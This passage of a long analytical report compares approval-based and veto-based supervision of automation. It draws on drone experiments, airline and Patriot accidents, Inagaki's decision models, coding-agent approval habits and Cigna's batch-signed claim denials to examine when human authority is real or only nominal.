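In the experiment, queues made up only 5 percent of the drones' waiting time in the quieter session and 11 percent in the busier one. Time spent waiting for the operator to notice that a drone needed something made up 63 and 72 percent. A veto arrangement removes waits for planned actions, because the computer goes ahead by itself. But the computer could not respond to a new threat or a changed order, so the drone still had to wait until somebody noticed.

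Four drones in one study may also be a much heavier load than four in another, because the workload depends on how many decisions each drone requires. In the MIT simulation, 19 targets required 38 arming and firing actions in half an hour, on top of replanning. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan report in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* that operators of simulated Tomahawk missiles, which flew themselves and needed only high-level decisions, coped with 12 but did significantly worse with 16.

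### Time and reliability

The time limit matters more when several proposals arrive at once. In a hypothetical case, four drones each announce an action at the same moment, the operator needs eight seconds to judge each action, and the veto window is 20 seconds. The operator has time to judge only two, so the other two go ahead unjudged. If exactly one of the four is faulty, and it is equally likely to be any of them, the operator stops it half the time. With a 40-second window, the operator could judge all four.

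Under management by consent, the operator judges every proposal however long it takes, but the last drone waits 32 seconds. In the MIT experiment, that drone would have missed its target, because the arming and firing periods together lasted 30 seconds. Management by exception therefore suits tasks with tight deadlines if the proposals are nearly always right, and management by consent suits tasks with time to spare. An operator who approves each proposal after a two-second glance would finish all four in eight seconds under either arrangement, with the same results. Something like this may have happened in the 2004 experiments.

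Reliability probably also explains part of the disagreement, because waiting for approval can only add delay if a computer's proposals are always right. The 2002 study deliberately varied the accuracy of its advice, so operators who approved each action had mistakes to catch. In the MIT simulation, the automatic firing followed its rules and went wrong only when commanders cancelled a target.

Approval can also lose its value when proposals are usually right. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe an experiment by Dunlap and colleagues (2006) in which operators supervised four, six or eight simulated combat drones and could accept a drone's plan, reject it, or submit another. Operators fell into "automatically accepting the usually correct proposals", a form of consent fatigue, and under higher levels of automation the drones attacked more objects that were not targets. A study with highly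 reliable automation may therefore find no difference between the arrangements because operators in both have stopped checking.

These explanations are reasonable, but the researchers did not test them against one another. The 2002 study varied the number of drones and the accuracy of the advice, and the 2004 follow-up varied the time limit. To show that time pressure reverses the advantage of consent, researchers would have to test both arrangements with the same drones and faults under several deadlines, and check that participants in the veto group sometimes let the timer run out.

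### Rare faults, short sessions and inexperienced operators

With three people per group, the MIT experiment could reliably detect only differences so large that the groups would hardly overlap. In a simple comparison of two groups of that size, the true difference must be about three standard deviations to give an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result. A finding of no difference between two of the groups is therefore very weak evidence that none exists, and the few differences that did reach significance may be larger than the real ones.

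Faults that occur rarely in service are even harder to study. Suppose operators miss 10 percent of faulty proposals under one arrangement and 20 percent under the other. Researchers would need to observe about 200 faults under each arrangement to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If one proposal in 1,000 is faulty, that takes 200,000 proposals per arrangement. At 38 proposals per half-hour session, the participants in each arrangement would have to work more than 2,600 hours in total.

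Experimenters plant faults much more often than they occur in real use. Participants therefore learn within minutes that the computer makes mistakes, and they watch it more closely than an operator who has not seen a mistake for a year. This probably makes both arrangements look safer than they would be in service. The effect may be larger for the veto, which depends on someone watching without being asked, but none of the experiments described here tested that.

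Most participants in the MIT study had a military background, and nine had some flying experience, but none had operated drones other than hobby models. They trained for 90 to 120 minutes and then worked for an hour. The study could not show how people's checking changes after weeks of harmless proposals, or whether professionals learn to use a veto window better with practice. People new to both arrangements may also find approval easier simply because the computer tells them when to act.

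The Patriot, the US Army's air-defence missile system, provides some evidence from professional use because it has both arrangements. An operator must approve a launch in semi-automatic mode, and has about 15 seconds to veto one in automatic mode. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan write that units typically left it in automatic mode. In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. Cummings and colleagues attribute these friendly-fire incidents to problems in automatic mode, including false targets on the radar screen and too little time to sort them out or to check by other means whether an aircraft was friendly.

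Their account of the 15 seconds is persuasive, but the accidents do not show which mode is safer. If crews spent nearly all their time in automatic mode, nearly all accidents would happen there even if semi-automatic mode were no safer. A comparison would need the number of hours in each mode or, better, the number of proposed launches. The crews also had confusing displays and too little training, and a crew in semi-automatic mode would have seen the same false targets. It might have approved the same launches, although it could have taken longer to ask about them if the apparent threat allowed.

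## Choosing between approval and veto, and changing over

The 206 airline pilots in Olson and Sarter's survey strongly preferred management by consent to both management by exception and full automation, most often citing control as the reason. Their preference shifted towards management by exception when time was short, workload was high or the task was not critical.

Pilots' experience of automation helps to explain the general preference. In the same survey, 78.2 percent said that automation had surprised them. Automation that waits for approval can still do more than a pilot expects, but it cannot start an action on its own. Many pilots also had trouble with overrides, which matter more under management by exception. Some found overriding too difficult, some too easy, and some both.

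Switching from consent to exception under time pressure would remove the approval step when pilots check worst, since Olson and Sarter's simulator pilots missed more faulty proposals when they were short of time. Time pressure probably weakens a veto too, because the pilot has to make the same check within a fixed window and also notice the announcement. The poor quality of hurried approvals is therefore a weak argument for exception. A better one is that waiting for approval does more harm when time is short. The survey recorded only pilots' preferences, so it cannot show whether that harm outweighs the harm from faulty proposals.

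### A rule for unanswered proposals

Let q be the share of proposals that are bad, H the harm when the automation carries out a bad one, and D the loss when a good one stays blocked. Suppose the operator answers the same proposals under both arrangements and judges them equally well. Whenever the operator answers, good proposals go ahead and bad ones do not under either arrangement, so the two differ only when nobody answers.

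Under consent, an unanswered proposal stays blocked. Nothing is lost if it was bad, and D is lost if it was good, so the average loss is (1 − q)D. Under exception, an unanswered proposal goes ahead, and the average loss is qH. Consent is better when

qH > (1 − q)D

In an invented example, 2 percent of a software agent's proposals are bad, and blocking a good one wastes five minutes of the user's time. Requiring approval is worthwhile only if H, the time needed to repair a bad action, satisfies 0.02 × H > 0.98 × 5. H must therefore exceed 4.9 / 0.02 = 245 minutes, or about four hours.

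The rule does not depend on how attentive the operator is. An operator who misses half the proposals loses more than one who misses a tenth, but the same arrangement is better for both.

The result depends heavily on q, which designers seldom know well. The threshold is 120 minutes if 4 percent of proposals are bad, 495 minutes if 1 percent are, and 4,995 minutes (more than 83 hours) if 0.1 percent are. An agent's requests to delete files and its requests to read them have different values of both q and H, so it makes little sense to choose one arrangement for a whole system.

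Also, q should be the share of bad proposals among those that go unanswered, which may be higher than the overall share. In the earlier descent example, a controller's late change makes the stored plan wrong and also keeps the crew too busy to respond. If 8 percent of unanswered proposals are bad, the threshold falls from 245 to about 58. A designer who used the overall figure of 2 percent would wrongly choose management by exception for any harm between about 58 and 245.

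### Unequal attention, delay and mistaken vetoes

In practice, an operator will not behave identically under both arrangements. Under consent, let a be the share of bad proposals the operator approves, b the share of good ones left unanswered or refused, and w the average cost of the extra waiting for each good proposal. Under exception, let v be the share of bad proposals the operator vetoes in time and u the share of good ones vetoed by mistake. Consent is better when

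q(1 − v − a)H > (1 − q)[(b − u)D + w]

The left side is the extra harm that consent prevents, and the right side is the extra loss it causes. Throughout the table, q is 2 percent and D is five minutes. In the starting case, the operator answers 90 percent of proposals under either arrangement and always judges correctly. The other rows differ from the starting case only as stated.

| Situation | Consent is better if H exceeds |
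|---|---|
| Equal attention, 90 percent answered | 245 minutes |
| Each answered approval delays a good action by an extra half minute | 466 minutes |
| Under exception, the operator mistakenly vetoes 5 percent of good proposals | 123 minutes |
| Under exception, the operator vetoes only 60 percent of bad proposals in time | 61 minutes |
| The same, and under consent the operator approves 30 percent of bad proposals | 245 minutes |
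| The same, but under consent the operator approves 40 percent of bad proposals | Never |

In the earlier example with a 10-second window, the chance of a timely veto was about 60 percent. A prompt that halts the work is harder to overlook than a countdown that ends by itself, which favours consent. But consent fatigue can cancel this advantage. Once the operator approves 40 percent of bad proposals, both arrangements let through the same number of them, and consent still blocks some good proposals.

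The testers Anthropic hired approved 86.4 percent of the dangerous commands they saw and so stopped 13.6 percent. For people like them, requiring approval would prevent more harm than a veto countdown only if they vetoed fewer than 13.6 percent of the same commands. They might well veto fewer, but the test did not include a countdown.

The delay from waiting for approval counts only by the amount it exceeds the veto window, because the window delays good actions too. The delay matters more when the operator is very attentive. If the operator answers 99 percent of proposals, both arrangements catch nearly every bad action, and the half-minute wait raises the threshold to about 2,670 minutes.

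Operators may often veto correct actions that look dangerous. In Pritchett and Fleming's study, pilots complied much less with automatic manoeuvres that climbed through another aircraft's altitude. A countdown could lead to more mistaken vetoes if operators veto any action they have not finished judging.

The pilots' stated exceptions fit this reasoning fairly well. A less critical task has a smaller H, and time pressure raises D and w. High workload is a weaker reason to prefer management by exception. It leaves more proposals unanswered under both arrangements, which makes the choice matter more but doesn't change which arrangement is better, unless busy people neglect prompts more than countdowns.

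### Actions that nobody can undo

H depends on whether somebody can reverse the action and whether anybody notices that it needs reversing. Suppose a bad action causes 1,000 minutes of harm if nobody notices it and takes 20 minutes to undo if somebody does. If the operator notices 90 percent of bad actions, the average harm is 118 minutes, which is below the threshold of 245, so exception is better. If the operator notices half of them, the average is 510 minutes, so consent is better. The two arrangements are equal at about 77 percent. An undo button is therefore a good reason to drop approval only where mistakes are easy to see.

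The designers of the MD-11 airliner used reversibility to decide what its systems could do unaided. According to Paul Oldale's *Douglas Flight Deck Design Philosophy*, the manufacturer automated most of the system reconfiguration that follows a malfunction. One electrical fault required 13 to 16 steps from the crew of the older DC-10 but none from the crew of an MD-11 in automatic mode. The MD-11's crew still had to perform irreversible actions manually, such as shutting down an engine, dumping fuel, discharging a fire extinguisher or disconnecting a generator.

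This division fits the choice rule. The automation can reopen a valve it closed by mistake, but it cannot put dumped fuel back in the tanks. Waiting for a pilot to decide whether to dump fuel seldom does much harm, since the crew usually have minutes to think. An engine fire is a harder case because delay also does damage, but shutting down a healthy engine may be worse.

Whether an action can be reversed is a poor guide on its own when the harm from not acting is irreversible. Toshiyuki Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, uses the Cali crash as an example. When the ground proximity warning sounded, the pilots applied full thrust and pulled up, but forgot to retract the speed brakes they had extended for the descent. Inagaki argues that automatic retraction could have prevented the crash, and that it is hard to imagine a pilot wanting full thrust and speed brakes together. In the terms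 used here, q is close to zero, a mistaken retraction is easy to reverse, and D is the loss of the aircraft. Asking for approval would have added a task in the few seconds when the crew had the least time for one.

### When a machine should act unasked

Inagaki, an engineer at the University of Tsukuba, has also used mathematical models to determine when a computer should stop waiting for a person. One model concerns an engine failure during takeoff. If the aircraft is below a decision speed called V1, the pilots should abandon the takeoff. Once it has reached V1, they should continue, because too little runway remains to stop. Near V1 they have one or two seconds to recognise the alert, work out what has happened, decide what to do and start to slow the aircraft.

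In the model, the engine alert may be false. The pilot may hesitate without reaching any view, or may misread the situation, since a burst tyre or a bird strike can resemble an engine failure. The loss from a wrong or late decision varies with the circumstances. Inagaki compared the expected loss after an alert when the pilot decides with the expected loss when the computer decides.

He found that the pilot should decide when the aircraft is far below V1, and that the computer should decide very close to V1 if the pilot might hesitate. In between, who should decide depends on the circumstances. If the pilot hesitates early in the takeoff run, there is still room to stop, and the pilot may know something the sensor does not detect. At 140 knots, the aircraft covers about 236 feet of runway every second, so a hesitation can do more harm than an occasional false alarm.

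Inagaki also considered how the pilot could keep the decision throughout. Pilots must interpret the alert "Engine failure" as "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, and they sometimes get this wrong. He proposed that the display show "Go" or "Abort" instead. In experiments with Takae and Moray, however, decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than when the computer could take over. These conclusions depend on the reliabilities and losses the researchers assumed, and a less reliable engine sensor would shrink the region in which the computer should decide.

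A later model deals with cars. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, compared a computer that warns a driver with one that brakes. (Thomas Sheridan devised the ten-level scale described earlier.) The car ahead slows sharply and the driver does nothing. To help, the computer must judge correctly that the situation is unsafe and that the driver is not braking. A warning prevents an accident only if the driver then responds:

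P(accident prevented by warning) = P(danger detected) × P(inaction detected) × P(driver responds)

Automatic braking doesn't depend on the driver responding to a warning, so it always prevents at least as many accidents as a warning does. If the computer detects 95 percent of dangers and 99 percent of cases where the driver fails to act, and 70 percent of drivers respond to a warning, then the warning prevents 66 percent of accidents and automatic braking prevents 94 percent.

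The computer also misjudges safe situations. If it does so 1 percent of the time, and one in 1,000 moments without braking is truly dangerous, either design will produce about ten false alarms per 1,000 such moments. A needless warning is annoying, but needless emergency braking may cause a rear-end collision. Over the same 1,000 moments, automatic braking prevents 0.28 more accidents than the warning, or one more accident for about every 35 needless brakings. It is therefore the better design if an accident does more than about 35 times the harm of a needless braking, ignoring the annoyance of false warnings.

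The computer can reduce false alarms by waiting for more evidence. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that this suits automatic braking better than a warning, because a later warning leaves the driver less time to react. The F-16's ground collision system likewise waits until the last safe moment to pull up.

### Whether people accept the takeover

In Inagaki and Sheridan's other case, the opposite of the first, a driver starts to change lanes without seeing a faster car coming up from behind. The computer can sound a warning, ignore the driver's steering for a while ("hard protection"), or stiffen the steering wheel so that the driver must push harder to continue ("soft protection"). Hard protection prevents the most accidents. But if the computer is wrong about the other car, hard protection also stops a proper lane change, whereas soft protection lets the driver complete it by pushing harder.

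In driving simulator experiments by Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, people readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept hard protection. The computer never misjudged the traffic or the driver, so computer error cannot explain the resistance. Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people accept a machine that does what they have failed to do, but may resist one that prevents what they want to do. They recommend designs such as soft protection, which the driver can override.

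Real systems make mistakes, which should make people less willing to accept them. Inagaki and Moray (1999) studied automation that changes its own level of control and found that people trusted it more when it was more reliable. They considered such automation necessary for safety but thought it far from obvious that people would accept it.

If the conjecture is right, the same person could welcome one kind of automatic action and switch off another that is just as accurate. A pilot may be glad when a descent starts automatically during a cabin call, but resent a computer that blocks a climb. Designers who test only the automation's accuracy would miss this, and could build a protective function that pilots disable.

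### Asking first, then acting

Some designs combine approval and veto by asking the operator first and acting if there is no answer. Inagaki describes a ground collision avoidance system for fighters that first gives the pilot a "pull-up" warning. The computer does nothing more if the pilot pulls up hard enough, but if the pilot does not respond, it takes control and flies the manoeuvre.

In a mixed design, the designer has to choose how long the system waits before acting. In an invented example, a good proposal loses 4 units of value for every minute it waits, a bad one does 2,000 units of harm, and 2 percent of proposals are bad. Waiting one more minute loses 0.98 × 4 = 3.92 units on average. If the operator has a probability p of answering in that minute, and any answer is correct, waiting avoids an average of 0.02 × 2,000 × p = 40p units of harm. Waiting is therefore worthwhile when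 p is above about 0.098.

The automation should wait just after the request, because the operator will probably answer soon. After several minutes without a reply, an answer in the next minute is much less likely, and the automation should eventually act if the loss from never taking the action is more than 40.8. If the loss is below that figure, the automation should keep waiting, as under plain management by consent. The plan may also go out of date during the wait, which raises q.

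In a mixed design, operators may stop answering approval requests if they repeatedly see the system carry out good proposals when the timer expires. The design then becomes management by exception with a long window, and the designer should judge it by the chance of a timely veto.

Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki simulated a nuclear power plant emergency to compare three arrangements: approval, a timed veto, and automatic action that the operator is told about afterwards. The task was to shut off the coolant flow in a pipe after a tube had burst in a steam generator. They modelled each step, such as sending the command to close the valve and checking its position, and ran the sequence many times with different reliabilities for the operator and the automation. The timed veto gave the shortest expected completion time, and acting first and then telling the operator gave the lowest workload. The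 best choice can therefore depend on what the designer wants to minimise, although the operators were simulated, and speed and workload do not measure how much harm each arrangement would do.

### How software users move from approval to monitoring

Users of coding agents often change arrangements on their own. Anthropic's early 2026 figures, described above, showed that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions. Blockchain News reports that this share passes 40 percent by about 750 sessions. In the longest sessions, the time Claude Code worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months, according to Anthropic's summary of its findings, as posted in CFA UK's Technology and Innovation Community.

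This growth was smooth across model releases, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the models' abilities were not the only cause. But the default settings at the time required approval for each action. Anthropic acknowledges, in the text The Greek Courier reprinted, that part of the shift may be users adjusting the product to match their preference for independence as they become familiar with it. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the tool enough to keep using it, and some may have been comfortable with automatic approval from the start.

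A user who has approved many harmless actions has evidence about q. After 500 harmless approvals of one type, a statistical rule of thumb puts q below about 0.6 percent with 95 percent confidence. With D at five minutes, the threshold for consent is then at least 828 minutes of repair work, or nearly 14 hours. It is reasonable to drop approval for actions that would take less time than that to repair, if the work stays similar and the user would have noticed any bad actions. The same 500 approvals would not justify letting the agent delete the only copy of a database without approval, because the possible harm is far above the threshold.

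Experienced users also interrupt Claude more often than new users do, but this is weak evidence that they supervise better. A user who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing the prompt, whereas a user who has switched to automatic approval must interrupt. Someone who objected to the same actions before and after switching would therefore interrupt more often afterward. To compare how well the two groups catch harmful actions, Anthropic would have to count refusals and interruptions together and know how many harmful actions each group faced.

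### Confusion at the changeover

Changing over creates a new way to fail, because the automation's mode can conflict with what the person is trying to do. On 24 April 1994, an Airbus A300-600 was approaching Nagoya in Japan when the copilot accidentally engaged the mode for abandoning a landing. The autopilot began trimming the aircraft's nose up to climb away, while the pilots pushed the controls forward to continue the landing. Olson explains that pilots could not override the autopilot of that time by pushing against it. The aircraft pitched up until it was almost vertical, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

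According to Inagaki, the pilot knew that the autopilot was in the wrong mode but did not follow the procedure to cancel it. Olson stresses that the crew did not understand why the aircraft was so hard to control. The accounts are compatible, because a pilot can know which mode the autopilot is in without knowing how it will respond to a push on the controls. The crew thought they were overriding the automation, but in that mode they could do so only by disconnecting it or selecting another mode.

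Operators can also be confused when they take over completely. A China Airlines 747 lost power in one engine while flying higher than it could sustain on the other three. As it slowed, the autopilot applied more and more control force to keep the wings level, but the displays made this hard to see. When the crew disconnected the autopilot, the force needed to fly by hand surprised them. The aircraft fell 30,000 feet and suffered structural damage before they recovered it. According to *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, a person who takes over has to understand both the situation and how the automation was handling it, which may take longer than doing the job without automation from the start.

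In Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace*, Pritchett, an aerospace engineer at Penn State, criticises automation that cannot detect its own limits and call for help, because its supervisor must wait for trouble and hope to intervene fast enough. She adds that people are poor monitors. Neogi, Graydon and colleagues (2025) qualify that common claim in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*. The 1951 report usually cited for it found that people are poor passive monitors, so some of the failure may lie in the tasks and displays that designers give them.

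Designers can reduce surprise by making the operator start every changeover, but this fails when the operator is overloaded. Inagaki's review of laboratory studies found mixed results. In a study by Hancock, Arthur and Caird, participants managed one of their tasks more efficiently when they chose when to use automation. Harris and colleagues found that letting a computer choose helped more than letting the operator choose when the workload could change abruptly. In another of their studies, tired people were less likely to switch the automation on, even when they were supposed to use it. Pilots who prefer management by exception under heavy workload may therefore be too busy to select it.

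If the computer starts the changeover, it needs a trigger. A defined event, such as an engine alert, is the simplest to build and the easiest for an operator to predict, but it is a poor measure of how busy a particular operator is. A measurement such as heart rate or pupil size reflects the individual operator's state, but sensors can react to brief, meaningless fluctuations, and some operators dislike being monitored. A trigger that is too sensitive can switch control back and forth. Scallen, Hancock and Duley alternated a tracking task between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds and found that very short cycles disrupted performance.

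The trigger must also be clear to the person affected by it. Neogi and colleagues discuss an automatic hover mode for electric aircraft that take off vertically. The mode could engage by itself below a certain speed, or it could also slow the aircraft to a hover at a chosen point. Some versions could weaken the pilot's awareness and ability to intervene, and would require frequent checks of the displays. US rules for airliners require equipment to behave in a "predictable and unambiguous" way. Under that standard, a mode that engages at a published speed has an advantage over one that engages when software infers that the pilot needs it.

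Training has not removed the problem. AIN's *Don't Let the Autoflight Bring You Down* (2024) notes that incident reports collected by NASA often involve pilots who are still working out in flight what the automatic flight system does. Drivers get far less training. Inagaki gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. If another car cuts in and the driver assumes the system is following the new car when it is still following the old one, neither the driver nor the system will brake. A display that marks the car the system is following would let the driver see the mistake in time.

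## Who holds authority and who carries responsibility

The rule for choosing between approval and veto assumed that operators can stop an action by refusing it, but they cannot always stop it. An employer may also put someone in charge of an action they barely understand, have only two seconds to judge, or would get into trouble for stopping.

### Four conditions for real authority

An operator has real authority over an action if four conditions hold. An outsider can check each one.

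- The operator knows what the automation is about to do. A tester can plant faulty proposals and ask the operator to explain what each would change.
- The operator has time to judge it. System logs show how long operators have, and trial runs show how long a proper check takes.
- A refusal works. A tester can refuse an action in a simulator and see whether it stops and stays stopped.
- The operator does not suffer for refusing. Personnel records show whether people who refuse often get worse ratings or extra work.

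If any condition fails, the approval or the veto is only nominal.

In an invented example, an operator understands 80 percent of proposals, has time for 70 percent, can make a refusal take effect for 95 percent, and feels free to refuse 90 percent. If these conditions are independent, all four hold for 48 percent of proposals. The figure could be as high as 70 percent, the limit set by the weakest condition, if the failures mostly affect the same proposals, or as low as 35 percent if they affect different ones. A stop button that always worked would raise the 48 percent only to 50, while enough time for every proposal would raise it to 68.

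The two arrangements tend to fail in different places.

| Condition | Management by consent | Management by exception |
|---|---|---|
| Knows what is proposed | Sees a request, but may not understand all its effects | May miss the announcement, or have to work out the action from the system's behaviour |
| Has time | Can take as long as the situation allows, unless requests pile up | Has only the veto window, or the time before an action does harm |
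| Can refuse | Blocks the action by doing nothing | Has to act, and the veto or override has to work |
| Does not suffer for refusing | Holds up the work by refusing | Stands out by stepping in, while letting the action run attracts no notice |

Consent has its clearest advantage in the third row, because the automation cannot start until the operator answers. It has little advantage in the first row. The pilots in Olson and Sarter's study could refuse any clearance but still approved faulty ones because they did not see what was wrong.

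The experiments described so far did not measure penalties for refusing. Refusal seems to be an ordinary part of the job for airline pilots, since more than a third of the Boeing 747-400 pilots in the Smith survey had rejected a clearance they could not make sense of. For a programmer, refusing an agent's request means a delay and perhaps some extra work. An employee whose manager counts completed cases may face a larger penalty.

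### Answering for a system that cannot be overruled

The pilot in command is legally and morally responsible for the flight. If the automation can block the pilot's actions, the pilot is responsible for an outcome that they may be unable to change. Olson calls this the responsibility-authority double bind and reports that research in several fields has linked separating responsibility from authority to poor operation. A pilot who cannot correct the automation afterwards has to foresee any conflict with it before choosing a mode. Olson considers it impossible to foresee every conflict, because the systems are complex and can malfunction, and designers cannot anticipate every situation either.

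Olson describes three ways in which machines limit a pilot's authority.

The most obvious way for a pilot to lose authority is for the machine to physically block the pilot's actions. Many aircraft with computer-controlled surfaces prevent the pilot from flying too fast or overstressing the airframe, and some trim systems do not respond to the pilot while the autopilot is on. Olson's example is the 1988 crash of an A320 at a flying display in France, which he attributes to the pilot's inability to understand and override the programmed limits. The official French inquiry put more weight on the crew, who had flown very low and slowly and added power too late. Such limits also prevent accidents, so the case against them depends on how often a pilot has a good reason to exceed them.

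A machine that is too complicated for pilots to assess can limit their authority. In the study by Layton, Smith and McCoy, pilots could have refused the planning aid's risky routes, but they didn't know enough to judge when to refuse.

Finally, a machine can be hard to reprogram. Pilots may know what is wrong and have the authority to change it, but lack the time to enter the new instructions. Most of the override difficulties in the study Olson cites were of this kind.

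Olson's list leaves out penalties for refusing, probably because those come from employers and circumstances, and his subject was the machine.

### Nagoya, 1994

Olson uses the China Airlines A300-600 crash at Nagoya to show what happens when pilots cannot override a system. He dates the crash to 24 April 1994, but it happened on 26 April. The official Japanese *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996), by the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission, describes a sequence of events that lasted 100 seconds.

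| Seconds | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The first officer, flying by hand at about 1,070 feet, accidentally triggers the lever for abandoning a landing. Thrust increases. |
| 13 | The crew engage both autopilots, which are still in the mode for abandoning a landing. |
| 13 to 31 | The horizontal stabilizer moves from 5.3 to 12.3 degrees nose-up, close to its limit, while the first officer pushes the control wheel forward. |
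| About 43 | The autopilots are off again, but the stabilizer stays where it is. |
| 57 | The captain takes over at about 510 feet. |
| 66 | Thrust increases sharply and the aircraft climbs steeply. During the climb the stabilizer moves partly back, to 7.4 degrees nose-up. |
| 86 | The aircraft reaches about 1,730 feet and begins to fall. |
| 100 | It hits the ground. |

The captain noticed the first mistake at once. He told the first officer to disengage the lever's mode and twice warned him that it was still on. He also told him to bring the aircraft back down to its proper path, so the first officer kept pushing the wheel against strong resistance.

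Pushing the wheel moved the elevators, the hinged surfaces at the back of the stabilizer, but it did not cancel the autopilot's commands to the stabilizer itself. The autopilot therefore kept trimming the nose up to counter the pilot's input. The crew continued the landing, unaware of how far out of trim the aircraft was. When the wing began to meet the air at too steep an angle, an automatic protection added thrust, which pushed the nose up further and left less time to recover.

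The crew could refuse the climb by disconnecting the autopilot, and did so after about 30 seconds. By then the stabilizer was close to its nose-up limit, where it stayed for more than 20 seconds, until the steep climb was starting. It then moved only partly back. This was a partial block, and the other two limits on Olson's list made it worse. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission found that the pilots did not sufficiently understand the mode change or the override, that the manufacturer's manual described the system unclearly, and that no warning alerted the pilots to the stabilizer's position.

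Airbus had already published a software change that would have made the autopilot disconnect when a pilot pushed hard enough on the wheel in this mode above 400 feet. The aircraft stayed above that height while the autopilots were on, so the change would probably have given the crew control. China Airlines had not installed it. Airbus had classed it as "recommended", and the French authorities had not promptly ordered airlines to adopt it. The commission listed all of this among twelve factors in the accident, along with the crew's errors. China Airlines had completed the modification by 7 September, less than five months after the crash.

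The captain was responsible for the flight, but the manufacturer, the regulator and the airline had already decided what pushing the control wheel would do. The commission doubted that more training could solve the problem, since people think less well under stress and crews rarely use some of these functions. Boeing made a similar decision on pilots' behalf when it designed MCAS on the 737 MAX to activate again five seconds after they had countered it.

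### Claim denials signed in batches

Health insurance offers an alleged case of nominal approval. Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", at Cigna, one of the largest US insurers. Software checked whether the diagnosis on a claim was among those for which Cigna considered the test or treatment necessary. If it was not, the claim went to a company doctor, who signed the denial.

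According to internal documents seen by the reporters, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to do 50 at a time: "We literally click and submit". Former employees said the doctors did not see patient records.

Even without the 1.2-second figure, the number of denials makes it likely that reviews were short. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Reviewing each claim for 30 seconds would have taken about 1,000 hours, or 25 weeks of full-time work.

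Cigna replied that the story was full of errors. It said that PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and that the software automatically approves and pays 94 percent of the claims it checks. It also said that the review takes place after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it, and that the treating doctor can appeal a denial or resubmit the claim with a corrected code. Cigna said its doctors review the claims whose codes do not match and have no incentive to deny them.

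In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed in a lawsuit brought by patients, Cigna's lawyers called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. They said the doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information, then decided whether to approve the denial. They did not give another figure.

The 94 percent figure is evidence that PxDx pays most claims quickly, but not of what the doctors did with the other 6 percent. Cigna's better argument is that the doctors did not need much time. If coverage depends only on whether two codes match, a doctor can confirm a mismatch almost instantly. But then the doctor uses no medical judgement, and the signature is a formality. If the decision calls for medical judgement, the doctor needs the patient's file.

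Nick van Terheyden's claim shows what the codes can leave out. Cigna refused to pay $350 for his vitamin D test, and on appeal a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because he had no documented deficiency before the test, although the test had found one. An independent reviewer decided that the test was medically necessary, and Cigna paid. Few patients reach an independent review, since Cigna estimated that 5 percent would appeal.

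The doctors could apparently refuse to sign, but it is less clear whether they would have faced consequences. ProPublica reports that they received monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had handled, which could put pressure on doctors who took time to read the cases, though it does not describe a doctor who got into trouble for being slow.

The patients' lawsuit has produced one ruling on this question. Cigna's plans said that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants Motion to Dismiss* (2025), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected the idea that an algorithm could make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button", finding that this reading conflicted with the plan's plain language. He had to take the patients' allegations as true at that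 stage, so he did not decide what Cigna's doctors had done. He also dismissed the patients' claim for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. According to their *Joint Stipulation* (2026), the two sides were still taking evidence in August 2026 and proposed that the patients seek permission in late October to sue on behalf of a larger group.

### Patriot in 2003

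When the US Army's Patriot missile system is in automatic mode, the crew's veto may be only nominal, since they have about 15 seconds to stop a launch. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan blamed that mode for the loss of both friendly aircraft that Patriot shot down during the invasion of Iraq. The official British account of the loss of one of them, a Tornado, does not support this.

According to the UK Ministry of Defence, the battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. The system signalled the target to identify itself as friendly but got no reply, and the crew launched. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the battery was in "autonomous mode", but this seems to mean that it lacked its communications equipment, not that it fired by itself.

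The Tornado shootdown was therefore closer to uninformed approval. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and the RAF inquiry thought that the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft if they had waited, because its flight path was changing. But their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. Refusing was also dangerous, since a crew who held fire against a real missile could have died, so the penalty for refusing can come from the threat itself and not only from an employer.

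The loss of the American F/A-18 on 2 April fits the description of a nominal veto better. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Defense Department official, describes a battery that had been tracking what looked like a ballistic missile. Its launchers were on standby, but its software was set to fire automatically. An officer ordered the crew to bring the launchers to "ready", meaning to prepare, and the system launched at the false track without anyone having decided to fire. The crew could have stopped a launch if they had expected one, but they did not realise the order would start it.

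SpaceNews reported that the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, found that Patriot had too much autonomy, which probably contributed to the losses, and that the troops should have had a greater part in choosing targets. The board also blamed poor identification equipment and the failure to combine data from different sensors. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18 percent of Patriot's engagements in the invasion. Since there were two incidents, that implies about 11 engagements in all. The rate was alarming, but there were too few engagements to determine how much of it came from the automatic mode.

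### Command or blame

Billings and the airline pilots in Olson and Sarter's survey favoured management by consent because it keeps the pilot in command. It guarantees one kind of control, since the automation cannot start an action while the operator is looking elsewhere.

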